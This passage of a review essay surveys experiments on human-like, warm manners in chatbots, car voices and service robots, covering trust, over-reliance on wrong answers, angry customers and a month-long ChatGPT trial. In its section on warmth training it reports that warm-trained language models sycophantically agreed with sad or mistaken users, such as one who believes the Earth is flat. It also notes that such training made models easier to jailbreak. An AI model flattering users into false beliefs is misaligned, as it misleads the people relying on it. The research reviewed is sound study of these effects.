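| Agreed with a wrong answer | 2.05 | .030 |
| Agreed with a right answer | 1.93 | .057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all questions | 1.60 | .077 |
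| Chose the correct option when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | .347 |
| Chose the correct option, all questions | 1.20 | .225 |

Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers because it was the only statistically significant one. But the effect on right answers was almost as large, which suggests that warmth made people more willing to agree with the chatbot whether or not it was right. The friendly voice in the invented example at the start had the same effect.

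The chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. This may be partly because each question had four options. Someone who rejects a wrong answer can still choose another wrong one, so agreeing with the chatbot when it is wrong lowers accuracy less than it would on a yes-or-no question.

At least eight tests of warmth produced one significant result, which is modest evidence even though the researchers had predicted more agreement. The participants were also unusual, because most people dropped out when asked to install the extension. Those who stayed may be less wary than most people, or more comfortable with technology.

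According to records of what people opened, 82 people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 never did. The warm chatbot did not make people check less. Whether people checked depended mainly on the person, and those who already trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere. Only 13% neither consulted another source nor asked the chatbot a further question.

People still accepted many wrong answers after checking, partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict. One asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants is better known, and some sources say elephants were first. A person who finds both claims has to choose between them, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's warm manner makes people more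 likely to choose its answer.

They also describe this influence as subconscious, because only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to trust it. Four of them counted it against the chatbot. The others' silence is consistent with an influence they didn't notice but, like the denials in the politeness experiment, isn't evidence of one.

### A human-like tone in the service of facts

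A persuasive manner can also lead people away from false beliefs. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 955 people who held an unfounded belief. About half believed a conspiracy theory, and the others believed another claim that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. Each person rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging two rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief using facts and evidence.

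The researchers instructed the model to write either in a neutral style or in one that closely imitated a person. They independently varied whether people were told they were talking to an AI or an "expert". People's confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and their confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the human-like style nor the "expert" label made a significant difference.

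People who start out very sure of something may give a slightly lower figure the second time for no particular reason. This could explain some of the fall, because the experiment had no comparison group that talked about something else. It wouldn't affect the comparison between the styles. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect of style or label. This is less decisive than it sounds, because it compares a simple statistical model with one that has several extra terms, and each unnecessary term counts against the larger model.

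Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45% wrote comments implying that they thought it was a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Both groups changed their views by about the same amount. On health topics, what people believe about the source may matter more. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI".

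A human-like style did not make good arguments more persuasive, which gives some reason to doubt that it would make bad ones much more persuasive. But these participants initially disagreed with the chatbot on a subject they had strong views about, and they received specific evidence, whereas Liao and Sundar's participants had asked a question and were waiting for an answer.

### Why the results differ

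The four experiments appear to conflict, but they measured different things.

| Experiment | What people had to decide | What they had to go on | Effect of the more human-like manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | How many points to entrust to the chatbot | A statement that it wanted points for itself | None |
| Liao and Sundar | Whether a health claim was credible | One false answer and, for some, a checking button | More belief in false claims |
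| Yazan and colleagues | Which of four answers was right | The web, where sources conflicted | More agreement with wrong answers |
| Boissin and colleagues | How sure they were of a belief they held | Specific evidence against it | None |

Entrusting points and believing a claim call for different kinds of trust. In an experiment with 270 Reddit users, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, separated three judgements about an assistant: its ability, its integrity, and its benevolence, meaning that it has the user's interests at heart. With perceived intelligence held constant, people who found the assistant more human-like also thought it more benevolent, but did not reliably rate its ability or integrity higher. This is only a correlation, though it fits the finding by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues that a human-like design did not make their chatbot seem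 more competent.

This distinction doesn't resolve the conflict by itself. The trust game depends on how benevolent the chatbot seems, which a friendly manner should improve, yet people sent no more points. The researchers' description of the chatbot's aims could explain this, because it contradicted any impression of benevolence. Liao and Sundar, by contrast, told their participants nothing that would make them suspicious of the health assistant.

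The stakes also differed, because people in the trust game could lose part of their own bonus, while those in the health experiment lost nothing by believing a false claim. People may judge more carefully when they could lose something by being wrong, but this might not protect everyone. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested several human-like designs of a financial adviser in an experiment with 1,256 people. People who knew little about finance placed more trust in the adviser's competence when it seemed more human-like, and therefore saw less risk in following its advice. Those who knew more saw greater risk.

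If a human-like manner causes these differences, it reassures the people who are least able to spot bad financial advice. However, the researchers based their analysis on how human-like each person found the adviser, not on which design that person saw. People may have rated the adviser as more human-like because they already trusted it.

Whether people could check what they were told explains more of the pattern. A friendly manner made a difference when people had one unsupported answer or several sources that disagreed, but not when they had clear information, such as a statement of the chatbot's aims or specific evidence about a belief. Similarly, in the experiments on voice, a voice mattered more when people couldn't judge the device's performance for themselves.

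This would also explain why access to the web did not protect Yazan and colleagues' participants, since their searches often did not settle the question. People talking to a device may be even worse off, because their hands or eyes are often busy and spoken answers usually come without links. A warm manner could therefore matter more in speech than in these text experiments, but none of them tested that.

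This explanation is tentative because it comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. Alternatively, a friendly manner could have only a small effect on belief in every setting. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ruled out all but small effects on points sent, and the plausible range for Yazan and colleagues' result includes small effects too.

### When warmth changes the answers

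The experiments by Liao and Sundar and by Yazan and colleagues compared warm and plain answers written to contain the same information. In a commercial product, however, a company may make a device sound warm by training its language model, which can also change what the device tells people.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and trained the models further on the result. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. All the questions had answers that could be marked right or wrong.

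The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the subject. After warmth training, the error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, and all five models got worse. For some questions, the researchers also added a sentence in which the user mentioned a feeling, praised the model or stated a false belief.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
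|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| An emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sycophantically sympathises and agrees. The paper's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points, but the table shows an average increase of 7.43 points on questions with nothing added.

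Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned from human writing that people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others. A model that learns to imitate their warmth may therefore also learn to avoid contradiction. This could explain why the warm models did worst with sad or mistaken users, whom a kind friend might hesitate to correct.

The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama model, which did worse on the knowledge test. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors to 6.99 points. The most useful check was training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points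 above. This suggests that further training doesn't harm accuracy in general, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

A company can also instruct a model to be warm without retraining it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this on two models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of their paper. The loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent than after training, but when users stated a false belief, errors still rose by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in the other.

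All five models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained finished models only for warmth, and a developer who rewards warmth and accuracy together might avoid much of the loss in accuracy. We therefore can't infer from these figures how many errors a friendly manner causes in current products.

Later work suggests that the choice of training examples matters. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into giving harmful output. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models, by contrast, refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang reduced the problem in four models by rewriting the users' side of the training conversations to be disagreeable while keeping the chatbot's replies warm and calming.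 Such examples may teach a model that it can be kind without giving in. However, Cheung and Yang were studying safety, and their method may not make factual answers more accurate.

If the loss of accuracy carries over to a product, it could cancel whatever users gain from a friendly manner. In the invented example, a 7.43-point drop in the device's own accuracy would cancel the friendly voice's benefit even with the most accurate device. A system such as GPT‑Live, which passes harder questions to a second model, might avoid some of the loss, because only the model that talks to the user needs to be warm. That model would still have to pass on unwelcome answers without softening them.

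Researchers can also easily miss sycophancy if they measure over-reliance only in cases where the user and the device disagree at first. If a user believes the Earth is flat and the device agrees in a warm voice, they would not count the mistake, even though the device may have made the user more certain of it.

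## Experiments on the situation: which tasks and moods suit a human-like device

Warm language models made more mistakes when users were sad, so a user's mood can affect what a device tells them. Mood can also affect how people react to a device that says the same thing to everyone. To study these reactions, researchers keep the device much the same and vary the user's mood, the task, or what has just gone wrong.

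This work suggests that designers should match a device's manner to its task, avoid raising expectations the device cannot meet, and give it a somewhat distant manner when the user is angry. Each of these rules holds in only some of the experiments.

### Drivers

Driving suits such experiments because researchers can count collisions without asking for opinions. In *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State*, Jonsson, Nass and colleagues (2005) had 40 adults drive a simulator that ran a PlayStation 2 racing game. Each person first watched five minutes of film clips that were either happy or both sad and disturbing. During the drive, a recorded female voice, playing a "Virtual Passenger" called Chris, made 36 remarks, such as asking whether the lanes were too narrow. Everyone heard the same words, but half of each mood group heard them in an energetic, happy tone and half in a subdued, sad one.

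Drivers whose mood matched the voice had less than half as many accidents as the others. Jonsson and colleagues suggest that people need less attention to follow a voice that matches their mood, which leaves more for the road. The result is surprising because matched drivers also talked to Chris more, and conversation often distracts drivers.

The evidence is weaker than that large difference suggests. With ten people in each combination of mood and voice, the result (*F* = 4.10) is almost exactly at the threshold for statistical significance (about 4.11). It implies a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, but the true figure could plausibly be from zero to 1.3. To measure attention, Jonsson and colleagues also timed how quickly drivers honked when they heard another horn, and found no significant difference. *Improving automotive safety by pairing driver emotion and car voice emotion*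 (2005) describes the same design with the same number of drivers, so it appears to be a second report of this experiment, not a replication.

The experiment also had no car without a voice, so even the matched voice might have caused some accidents that silence would have prevented. The researchers knew each driver's mood because they had induced it, whereas a real car would have to detect it. If it guessed wrong, the driver would hear the mismatched voice, and nobody tested whether a neutral voice would be a safe default. Jonsson and colleagues add that a voice should adapt slowly, because one that changed with every brief change in mood would be disturbing.

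"Upset" in this study meant sad, frightened or guilty. The mood questionnaire's twelve adjectives did not include "angry", so the result provides little evidence about road rage. *Improving driver emotions with affective strategies* compared coloured light, a visual notification, an ordinary voice assistant and an empathic one in a simulator study with 30 sad and 30 angry drivers. The empathic assistant improved drivers' moods the most, but a better mood doesn't guarantee fewer crashes.

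Sympathy may matter less than tact. UXPA Magazine describes a test in Nass's laboratory in which a car voice told people that they were not driving very well. The drivers resented this and drove worse, and a second warning made their driving worse still. When the voice told them to pull over, at least one driver became so angry that they crashed. Jonsson and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which comments on bad driving clearly helped only if they blamed the road conditions rather than the driver. If the driver was at fault, such a comment improves their driving by giving them a false explanation for their mistakes.

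### Trust in a self-driving car

*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) tested whether human-like cues make people trust a self-driving car. In a simulator, 100 people used either an ordinary car, a car that could control its own steering and speed, or the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. In the plain self-driving car, the experimenter explained the features and what was about to happen, while in Iris the recorded voice gave nearly the same explanations.

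People drove one course of about six minutes, answered questions, and then drove another. Near the end of the second course, a vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash the researchers had made almost impossible to avoid. The researchers treated a smaller rise in heart rate and a less startled reaction as signs of trust. In the table, scores marked "standardised" show how far each group was from the average of all participants.

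| Measure | Ordinary car | Plain self-driving car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived mental abilities (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Self-reported trust (standardised) | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash (standardised) | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car and its makers (standardised) | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Share of time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Waytz and colleagues combined the questionnaire and the physical reactions into one measure of trust, which was 0.48 standard deviations higher for Iris than for the plain self-driving car. The physical reactions alone differed clearly between the two cars, by 0.68 standard deviations, but the questionnaire answers about trust did not differ significantly (*p* = .14).

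Iris drove exactly as the plain car did, so the extra trust people placed in it was unwarranted. People also rated Iris higher on questions about mental abilities, which covered how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route, although its abilities were no better. Their inference was understandable, since a car that announces what is about to happen seems to have noticed it, but the researchers had set the recordings to play at fixed points.

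Extra trust isn't always excessive, though. A nervous person in a good self-driving car may grab the wheel when they shouldn't, and a reassuring voice could prevent that. To test whether Iris made people safer, the researchers would have needed a car that sometimes made mistakes an alert driver could correct. They could then have counted how often people took over when they should have and when they shouldn't have. Nobody could do much about this crash, and staying calm after an impact doesn't show whether someone would have braked in time to prevent one. People in Iris looked away from the road no more than those in the plain car, which is mildly reassuring, but the courses were short.

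People also blamed Iris and its makers less for the crash. This was fair, because the other vehicle caused it. It would be a problem if a pleasant voice also reduced blame for crashes the car caused, but Waytz and colleagues did not test this. General Motors, which helped pay for the study, would have an interest in the answer.

### Angry customers

People often contact customer service because something has gone wrong, so many are annoyed before the conversation starts. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) began with 34,639 conversations that customers of a mobile phone company had rated. The company's text chatbot had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a page about her likes and dislikes. Customers who called the chatbot by its name gave lower ratings if they also used angry words, but there was no significant difference among customers who used no angry words.

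The chatbot might have made some of these customers angry, so Crolic and colleagues ran experiments. In the first, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. In the angry version of the story, the camera had also come late, and customer service had put them on hold and passed them around. Participants then typed to either an "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and used "I". Both chatbots ended by promising that a representative would be in touch. A further experiment used a sad version of the story.

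| Mood the story was meant to create | Satisfaction with the plain chatbot (out of 5 stars) | Satisfaction with Jamie (out of 5 stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

Making the chatbot human-like had statistically significant but opposite effects for angry and sad customers. The difference for neutral customers was not significant.

The "neutral" customers were not very neutral, however. A separate group who read the stories rated the anger they would expect to feel at 5.46 out of 7 after the neutral version and 6.06 after the angry one. Part of the difference may come from the events in the angry story, because someone whom several employees have already failed to help may react badly to another "assistant" with a first name.

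Crolic and colleagues attribute the result to Jamie's name and face, which led people to expect more help than they got. In another experiment, people expected more help from Jamie (5.50 out of 7) than from the automated centre (4.94) before the chat, but afterwards they rated the help they had received about equally (3.88 and 4.09). Angry customers were less willing to buy from the company after dealing with Jamie (2.73 out of 7, against 3.57), while neutral customers were not. The researchers argue that anger makes people look for someone to blame and punish.

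Jamie's human-like cues raised customers' expectations too high, whatever their mood. A company that tracks only sales would notice the problem only when customers are angry. Raised expectations don't fully explain the results, however. Crolic and colleagues could not show that expectations had a stronger effect on willingness to buy among angry customers than among neutral ones. It is also unclear why sad customers were happier with Jamie if people expected more of it and were then disappointed. Perhaps they found some comfort in its human-like manner, even though it didn't solve their problem.

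### Meeting expectations or lowering them

In one experiment by Crolic and colleagues, all 365 people read an angry story. When the chatbot fully answered their questions, people thought equally well of the company whichever chatbot they had used. When the answers were vague, ratings of the company fell from 5.06 out of 7 with the plain chatbot to 4.69 with a chatbot that had a name and said "I", and to 4.28 when it also had a face. This supports the rule about expectations, since the human-like cues did no harm when the chatbot could do what people wanted.

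In the last experiment, some people first read a warning that the chatbot was "just a bot" and that they should not get their hopes too high. The warning removed the difference in what people expected of the two chatbots.

| Rating of the company by angry customers (out of 7) | Plain chatbot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.63 | 3.90 |
| Warning | 4.25 | 4.32 |

The company still got its highest rating when the chatbot was plain and gave no warning. With Jamie, the warning mainly served to undo an impression that the chatbot's name and face had created. But the warning has a value to customers that these ratings don't measure, because someone who knows that a chatbot probably can't help may stop sooner and telephone instead.

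Crolic and colleagues' experiments used scripted text chatbots. Current systems can solve far more problems, so they should disappoint people less often. But a service agent also needs permission to act. A device that talks fluently about a late parcel but isn't allowed to issue a refund could still raise expectations the way Jamie did.

### Distance, sympathy and refunds

Text might suit angry customers better than speech if a human-like manner annoys them. In *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service* (2026), Septianto describes experiments published in the *European Journal of Marketing* in which people dealt with a text chatbot or a voicebot after a service failure. Those who used text felt more relief, and those who felt more relief rated the service more highly. Septianto, a marketing researcher who worked on the experiments, suggests that typing gives people time to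 cool down because it is slower than speaking.

That is plausible, but text also lets customers reread an answer and keep a record of what the company promised. Researchers could test Septianto's explanation with a voicebot that speaks at an ordinary pace but leaves longer pauses. If time is what matters, the pauses should bring relief too. The best channel may also differ from the one people would choose. Septianto cites an industry survey in which 27% of people preferred a telephone call and 12% preferred web chat if they knew their problem would be resolved.

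Other experiments don't fit the rule about keeping one's distance. Septianto also describes a study from the *Journal of Business Research* in which a robot told angry customers either "I understand you are feeling angry" or "I understand you are feeling bad". Naming the anger made the robot seem more emotionally competent and left customers more satisfied. The first sentence is at least as human-like as the second, and it addresses the anger more directly.

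The researchers had written the robot's lines, so it always named the right emotion. A real device can get this wrong, and a customer who is only disappointed might not like being told that they are angry. Even a correct guess can mislead a customer into assuming that the device also understands why they are angry, much as students in an earlier experiment assumed that ChatGPT's voice mode would recognise sarcasm it could not detect.

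Bruder and Paul (2026), in *Service robot failure*, found another case in which a more human-like device did better after a failure. They ran five studies of restaurant service robots that made mistakes. When customers received money as compensation, the robot's voice made no difference. When they received none, a human-like voice improved their opinion of the brand and their satisfaction with the robot, but a human-like appearance did not. According to Bruder and Paul, the voice made customers feel supported.

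It is doubtful that a human-like voice helps customers when it makes them feel better about a bad meal or a long wait for which they receive no compensation. Bruder and Paul recommend human-like voices to managers who are unable or unwilling to pay compensation, and advise companies with machine-like voices to be ready to pay it every time. If the voice makes people less likely to ask for money they are owed, it costs them money, even though their satisfaction scores would make it look like a success.

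Earlier studies of failing robots disagree. In Bruder and Paul's review, two studies found that people are more forgiving of less human-like robots, while another found that people blame a more human-like robot more and the company less. A 2021 study by Choi and colleagues, also in the review, found that human-like robots seemed warmer, which made some failures more damaging to customers' satisfaction but made apologies and explanations more effective. *When chatbots cause trouble* adds that the effect of a chatbot's failure on the brand depends on the chatbot's conversational style and on how critical the service is.

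Choi and colleagues' result suggests a way to reconcile the other findings. Jamie's name and face appeared before the chatbot had done anything, so they set expectations for how it would perform. In Bruder and Paul's studies, the voice affected how people felt about an attempt to make amends. A human-like manner may therefore be risky at the start of a complaint but useful once the device has to apologise. No experiment has tested this by changing the manner partway through a conversation.

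### Sensitive matters

Some people prefer dealing with a machine because they don't want anyone to know what they say. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas and colleagues had 239 people talk to a virtual human, an animated on-screen interviewer that asked personal questions. They told some participants that the interviewer was automated and others that a person controlled it.

People who believed the interviewer was automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves and tried less to make a good impression. They showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The observers' ratings make this stronger evidence than a questionnaire alone.

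The interviewer had a human-like face and voice under both descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show that a machine-like manner helps people open up. Gong and Nass's students wrote the most to the interviewer with both a human face and a human voice. The two results are compatible if people disclose most when something talks to them like a person but they believe no person is listening.

This can help the user. A doctor needs to know about drinking, unsafe sex or suicidal thoughts, but patients often hide them to avoid being judged. Talking can also be a relief in itself. Gambino and colleagues cite an experiment by Ho and colleagues in which people benefited from disclosing their feelings to what they believed was a chatbot, as they do with a person.

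But a person who feels unobserved may be mistaken. Human observers rated the people in Lucas and colleagues' experiment, including those who believed they were talking only to a machine. Outside a laboratory, a company may store a recording of a conversation with a device, let employees review it or use it to choose advertisements. The recording can also be more complete than a human listener's memory and last longer.

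The same belief that leads patients to tell the truth can lead customers to tell a company more than they would knowingly agree to share. Whether it helps or exposes them depends on who receives the information and what the recipient does with it, and users can't tell either from the device's voice. Just before asking a sensitive question, a device could say who will see the answer. Some people would then say less, but they would be making an informed choice.

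People making embarrassing purchases usually want to say as little as possible. *Robots Do Not Judge* (Holthöwer and van Doorn, 2023) reports five studies of embarrassing encounters, such as getting medicine for a sexually transmitted disease. People felt less judged by a robot than by a human and preferred to buy from the robot. This advantage shrank when the robot looked very human-like, because people began to feel judged again.

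In two experiments for a student thesis, Schmitt (2025) found that AI assistance made customers feel less judged but did not make them more likely to buy or to forgive a failure.

Human-like cues may therefore suit interviews better than pharmacy sales. An interviewer has to get people to talk, and a human-like manner can help with that, while someone buying an embarrassing medicine mostly wants to finish quickly. This explanation comes from comparing separate studies, so it needs a direct test.

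### Matching the device to the job

The idea that a device's manner should suit its task goes back to a 2003 paper on robots by Goetz, Kiesler and Powers. In their first experiment, people preferred more human-like robots for jobs that require more social skill. In two others, people were given a task by a robot with either a playful or a serious manner. They complied more with the playful robot when asked to invent a recipe by tasting jelly beans, and more with the serious one when asked to exercise.

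The experiments measured whether people did what the robot asked. Encouragement to exercise for longer usually does people good, but a manner that suits the task might make them equally willing to follow a bad instruction. A serious manner would then be most persuasive in serious matters, such as medicine doses, where following a wrong answer does the most harm.

Later studies mostly support matching as a way to please people. *How smart should a service robot be* (2022) found that robots designed to respond to feelings mainly benefit full-service companies, while mechanical ones suit low-cost companies better. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with eight sliders as they talked to it about stress, a nightmare or a problem at work. People wanted different personalities for different tasks, but always wanted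 the chatbot to be engaged, decent and helpful. Their choices show what they liked, but not which personality would give them better advice.

People's sense of which voice suits a task may also reflect stereotypes. Gambino and colleagues cite a study in which people thought better of a self-driving car when its voice was informative and male or sociable and female. A designer who matches voices to tasks this way would please more users but also reinforce their prejudices.

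Matching an identity to a job also has a limited effect on what people believe. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 Americans health advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the advice most credible when it was attributed to the human nurse. However, whether the advice agreed with common sense mattered about as much, and sometimes more, especially when the subject was chest pain.

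The surprising advice in this experiment was accurate, so people were judging good advice more harshly because it was unexpected. The danger was that they would believe too little, whereas with false health advice, as in Liao and Sundar's experiment, it is that people believe too much. The right identity also depended on the user, since people who were more sceptical of medicine thought the AI nurse more competent and the human nurse less so. A company that used one identity for every patient would gain trust from some and lose it from others.

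### What the pooled studies show

In 2021 Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch published a meta-analysis of human-like robots, combining the results of 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. They estimated the average effect of human-like design and examined which circumstances make it larger or smaller. The overall effect was positive and medium-sized, but most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot. When the researchers separated the outcomes, they found no positive effect on how safe people felt, on empathy or on how well people performed the task.

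Human-like design helped consistently when the interaction was social, but not in other uses of robots. This fits the rule about matching the design to the task.

Blut and colleagues, also in 2021, combined 108 samples, totalling 11,053 people who had dealt with service robots, chatbots and other AI. They found that the link between seeing a device as human-like and being willing to use it depended on the kind of service and on the robot's gender. People seemed to want to use human-like devices largely because they found them more intelligent and useful, and less because they felt a bond with them. Being more useful is a good reason to choose a device, but if only its name and voice are different, people are choosing it because of a false impression.

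Neither meta-analysis can establish whether human-like cues improve decisions, because few of the original studies measured that. Both also include many older devices that did much less than current ones. Their findings on whether human-like cues make people's impressions better or worse will probably stay accurate longer than any exact average.

### Comparing the situations

The three rules can conflict. Selling medicine is a social job, so the matching rule suggests a friendly, human-like device, but a customer with an embarrassing illness may prefer an obvious machine. A distant manner would have been wrong for customers who wanted a robot to recognise their anger, and for the sad customers in Crolic and colleagues' study if a company had used it with everyone who complained.

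The rule about expectations is different because it concerns what the device can do. Matching the task and keeping one's distance can make people more satisfied with any device, even one that gives bad answers. Setting accurate expectations helps people decide whether to use the device, whatever their mood. The sad customers, who were more satisfied with Jamie although it gave them no more help, are an exception to this rule only if the aim is to satisfy people rather than to avoid misleading them.

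| Situation | Effect of the human-like cue | Size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving while happy or upset | Fewer accidents when the voice's mood matches the driver's | Less than half as many as with a mismatched voice | Weak: 40 people, a borderline result and no silent car |
| Using a self-driving car | More trust and less blame | 0.48 standard deviations for trust | Moderate for trust, none on whether it was deserved |
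| Complaining while angry | Lower satisfaction, unless the device solves the problem | About half a star out of five | Moderate: several experiments agree, but people imagined the situation |
| Complaining while sad | Higher satisfaction | About 0.6 stars out of five | Weak: one experiment |
| After a failure, without compensation | A human-like voice improves opinions of the brand and robot | No effect once customers receive money | Moderate: five studies, all about restaurants |
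| Answering personal questions | More openness if people think a human-like interviewer is automated | Seen in both self-reports and observers' ratings | Moderate: one experiment, which varied the belief and not the cues |
| Making an embarrassing purchase | People feel more judged by a very human-like robot | Reduces the robot's advantage over a human seller | Moderate: five studies |
| Doing a playful or serious task | People comply more when the robot's manner matches | Direction clearer than size | Weak: one kind of task for each manner |
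| Dealing with robots in general | Better impressions, but no clear gain in performance | Medium on average | Strong for impressions, weaker for decisions |

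## Weeks of use: a month-long trial, usage records and user surveys

Most of the experiments described so far ended within about an hour, and many participants were using the device for the first time. But a smart speaker's owner may talk to it every day for years. A voice that impresses people on the first day could go unnoticed after a month, as the novelty explanation predicts. It could also become more persuasive if the user gets into the habit of accepting answers without checking them.

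Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, cite research suggesting that people need about a week of regular conversation to form a relationship with a chatbot, so a single session would be too short to study attachment.

Researchers can reduce the effect of novelty by recruiting people who already use a device. *Beyond Her* (2026) took this approach in a 14-day study of 102 people who talked to role-playing AI companions. But people who still use a device after several months mostly like it, and many of those it annoyed have stopped. Because of this self-selection, experienced users are a poor guide to how a device would affect everyone else. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning people to a device at random and following them for weeks.

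### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI ran a 28-day trial with 981 adults, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). Participants used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Nearly 70% had never used its voice mode before.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to use ordinary ChatGPT in text, a neutral voice instructed to be professional and emotionally distant, or an engaging voice that was more responsive and expressive. The two voices therefore differed in what they said as well as in how they sounded.

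Independently of this, some people could talk about anything they liked, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others received a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Combining the conditions made nine groups of about 109 people each.

Fang and colleagues used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it, while problematic use meant using it excessively or compulsively. The table shows results from the paper's first version (March 2025). The two middle columns compare each voice with text among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, and the last column shows the outcomes associated with spending more time.

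| Outcome (range of scale) | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people (0 to 5) | No clear difference | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Both voices seemed to do better than text, but the differences were tiny, since 0.04 points of loneliness is about 0.05 standard deviations. The advantage disappeared with longer daily use, and people who talked to the neutral voice for longer had less contact with others and more problematic use than people who typed for as long.

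Fang and colleagues have since revised the paper, which no longer reports the favourable result for voice. It now reports no significant effects of the assigned mode or the kind of conversation. People who chose to use the chatbot more still had worse outcomes, whichever version of it they had.

### Why equal time is not a fair comparison

The first version's results depended on holding time of use constant, but people chose how long to talk, and the interface they were given affected their choice. They spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice.

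Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore a fairly heavy text user, while someone who talked to the engaging voice for six minutes a day was about average. If lonely people tend to use any chatbot more, comparing the two groups at six minutes would compare unusually lonely text users with ordinary voice users. The voice would then look better even if it had no effect on anyone.

The adjustment can be roughly undone. If the last column of the table gives the change for each extra minute a day, then the difference between the groups as the researchers originally assigned them is:

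difference at equal time + (change per minute × extra minutes)

People with the engaging voice spent 1.81 minutes more than those with text. Including that extra time, the difference is −0.03 + 0.03 × 1.81, or about +0.02, for loneliness and −0.11 + 0.10 × 1.81, or about +0.07, for emotional dependence. Both small advantages become disadvantages, which are even less certain. These sums use rounded figures and don't show that the engaging voice did harm, but they suggest that its apparent benefit came from the adjustment, and they are consistent with the revised finding of no significant effect.

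The link between heavy use and worse outcomes has a similar weakness. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but people who are already lonely may also use a chatbot more. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues argue in a May 2025 commentary, *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, that the second explanation is at least as plausible, especially since the average participant used the chatbot for about five minutes a day.

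Ophir and colleagues give the example of Jonny, who starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, uses the chatbot a lot, and ends the month at 22, still lonelier than most participants. They say that the analysis would link his heavy use with his high final score. This isn't quite right, because Fang and colleagues took each person's starting score into account. Someone who started at 32 would be expected to finish at about 30, so Jonny's 22 would count in the chatbot's favour.

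Ophir and colleagues also recommend analysing how much each person changed, rather than their level at the end. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, had already done this for the same trial and found that people who used the chatbot more lost more contact with others over the month (*r* = −0.22), although time spent using it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in this change.

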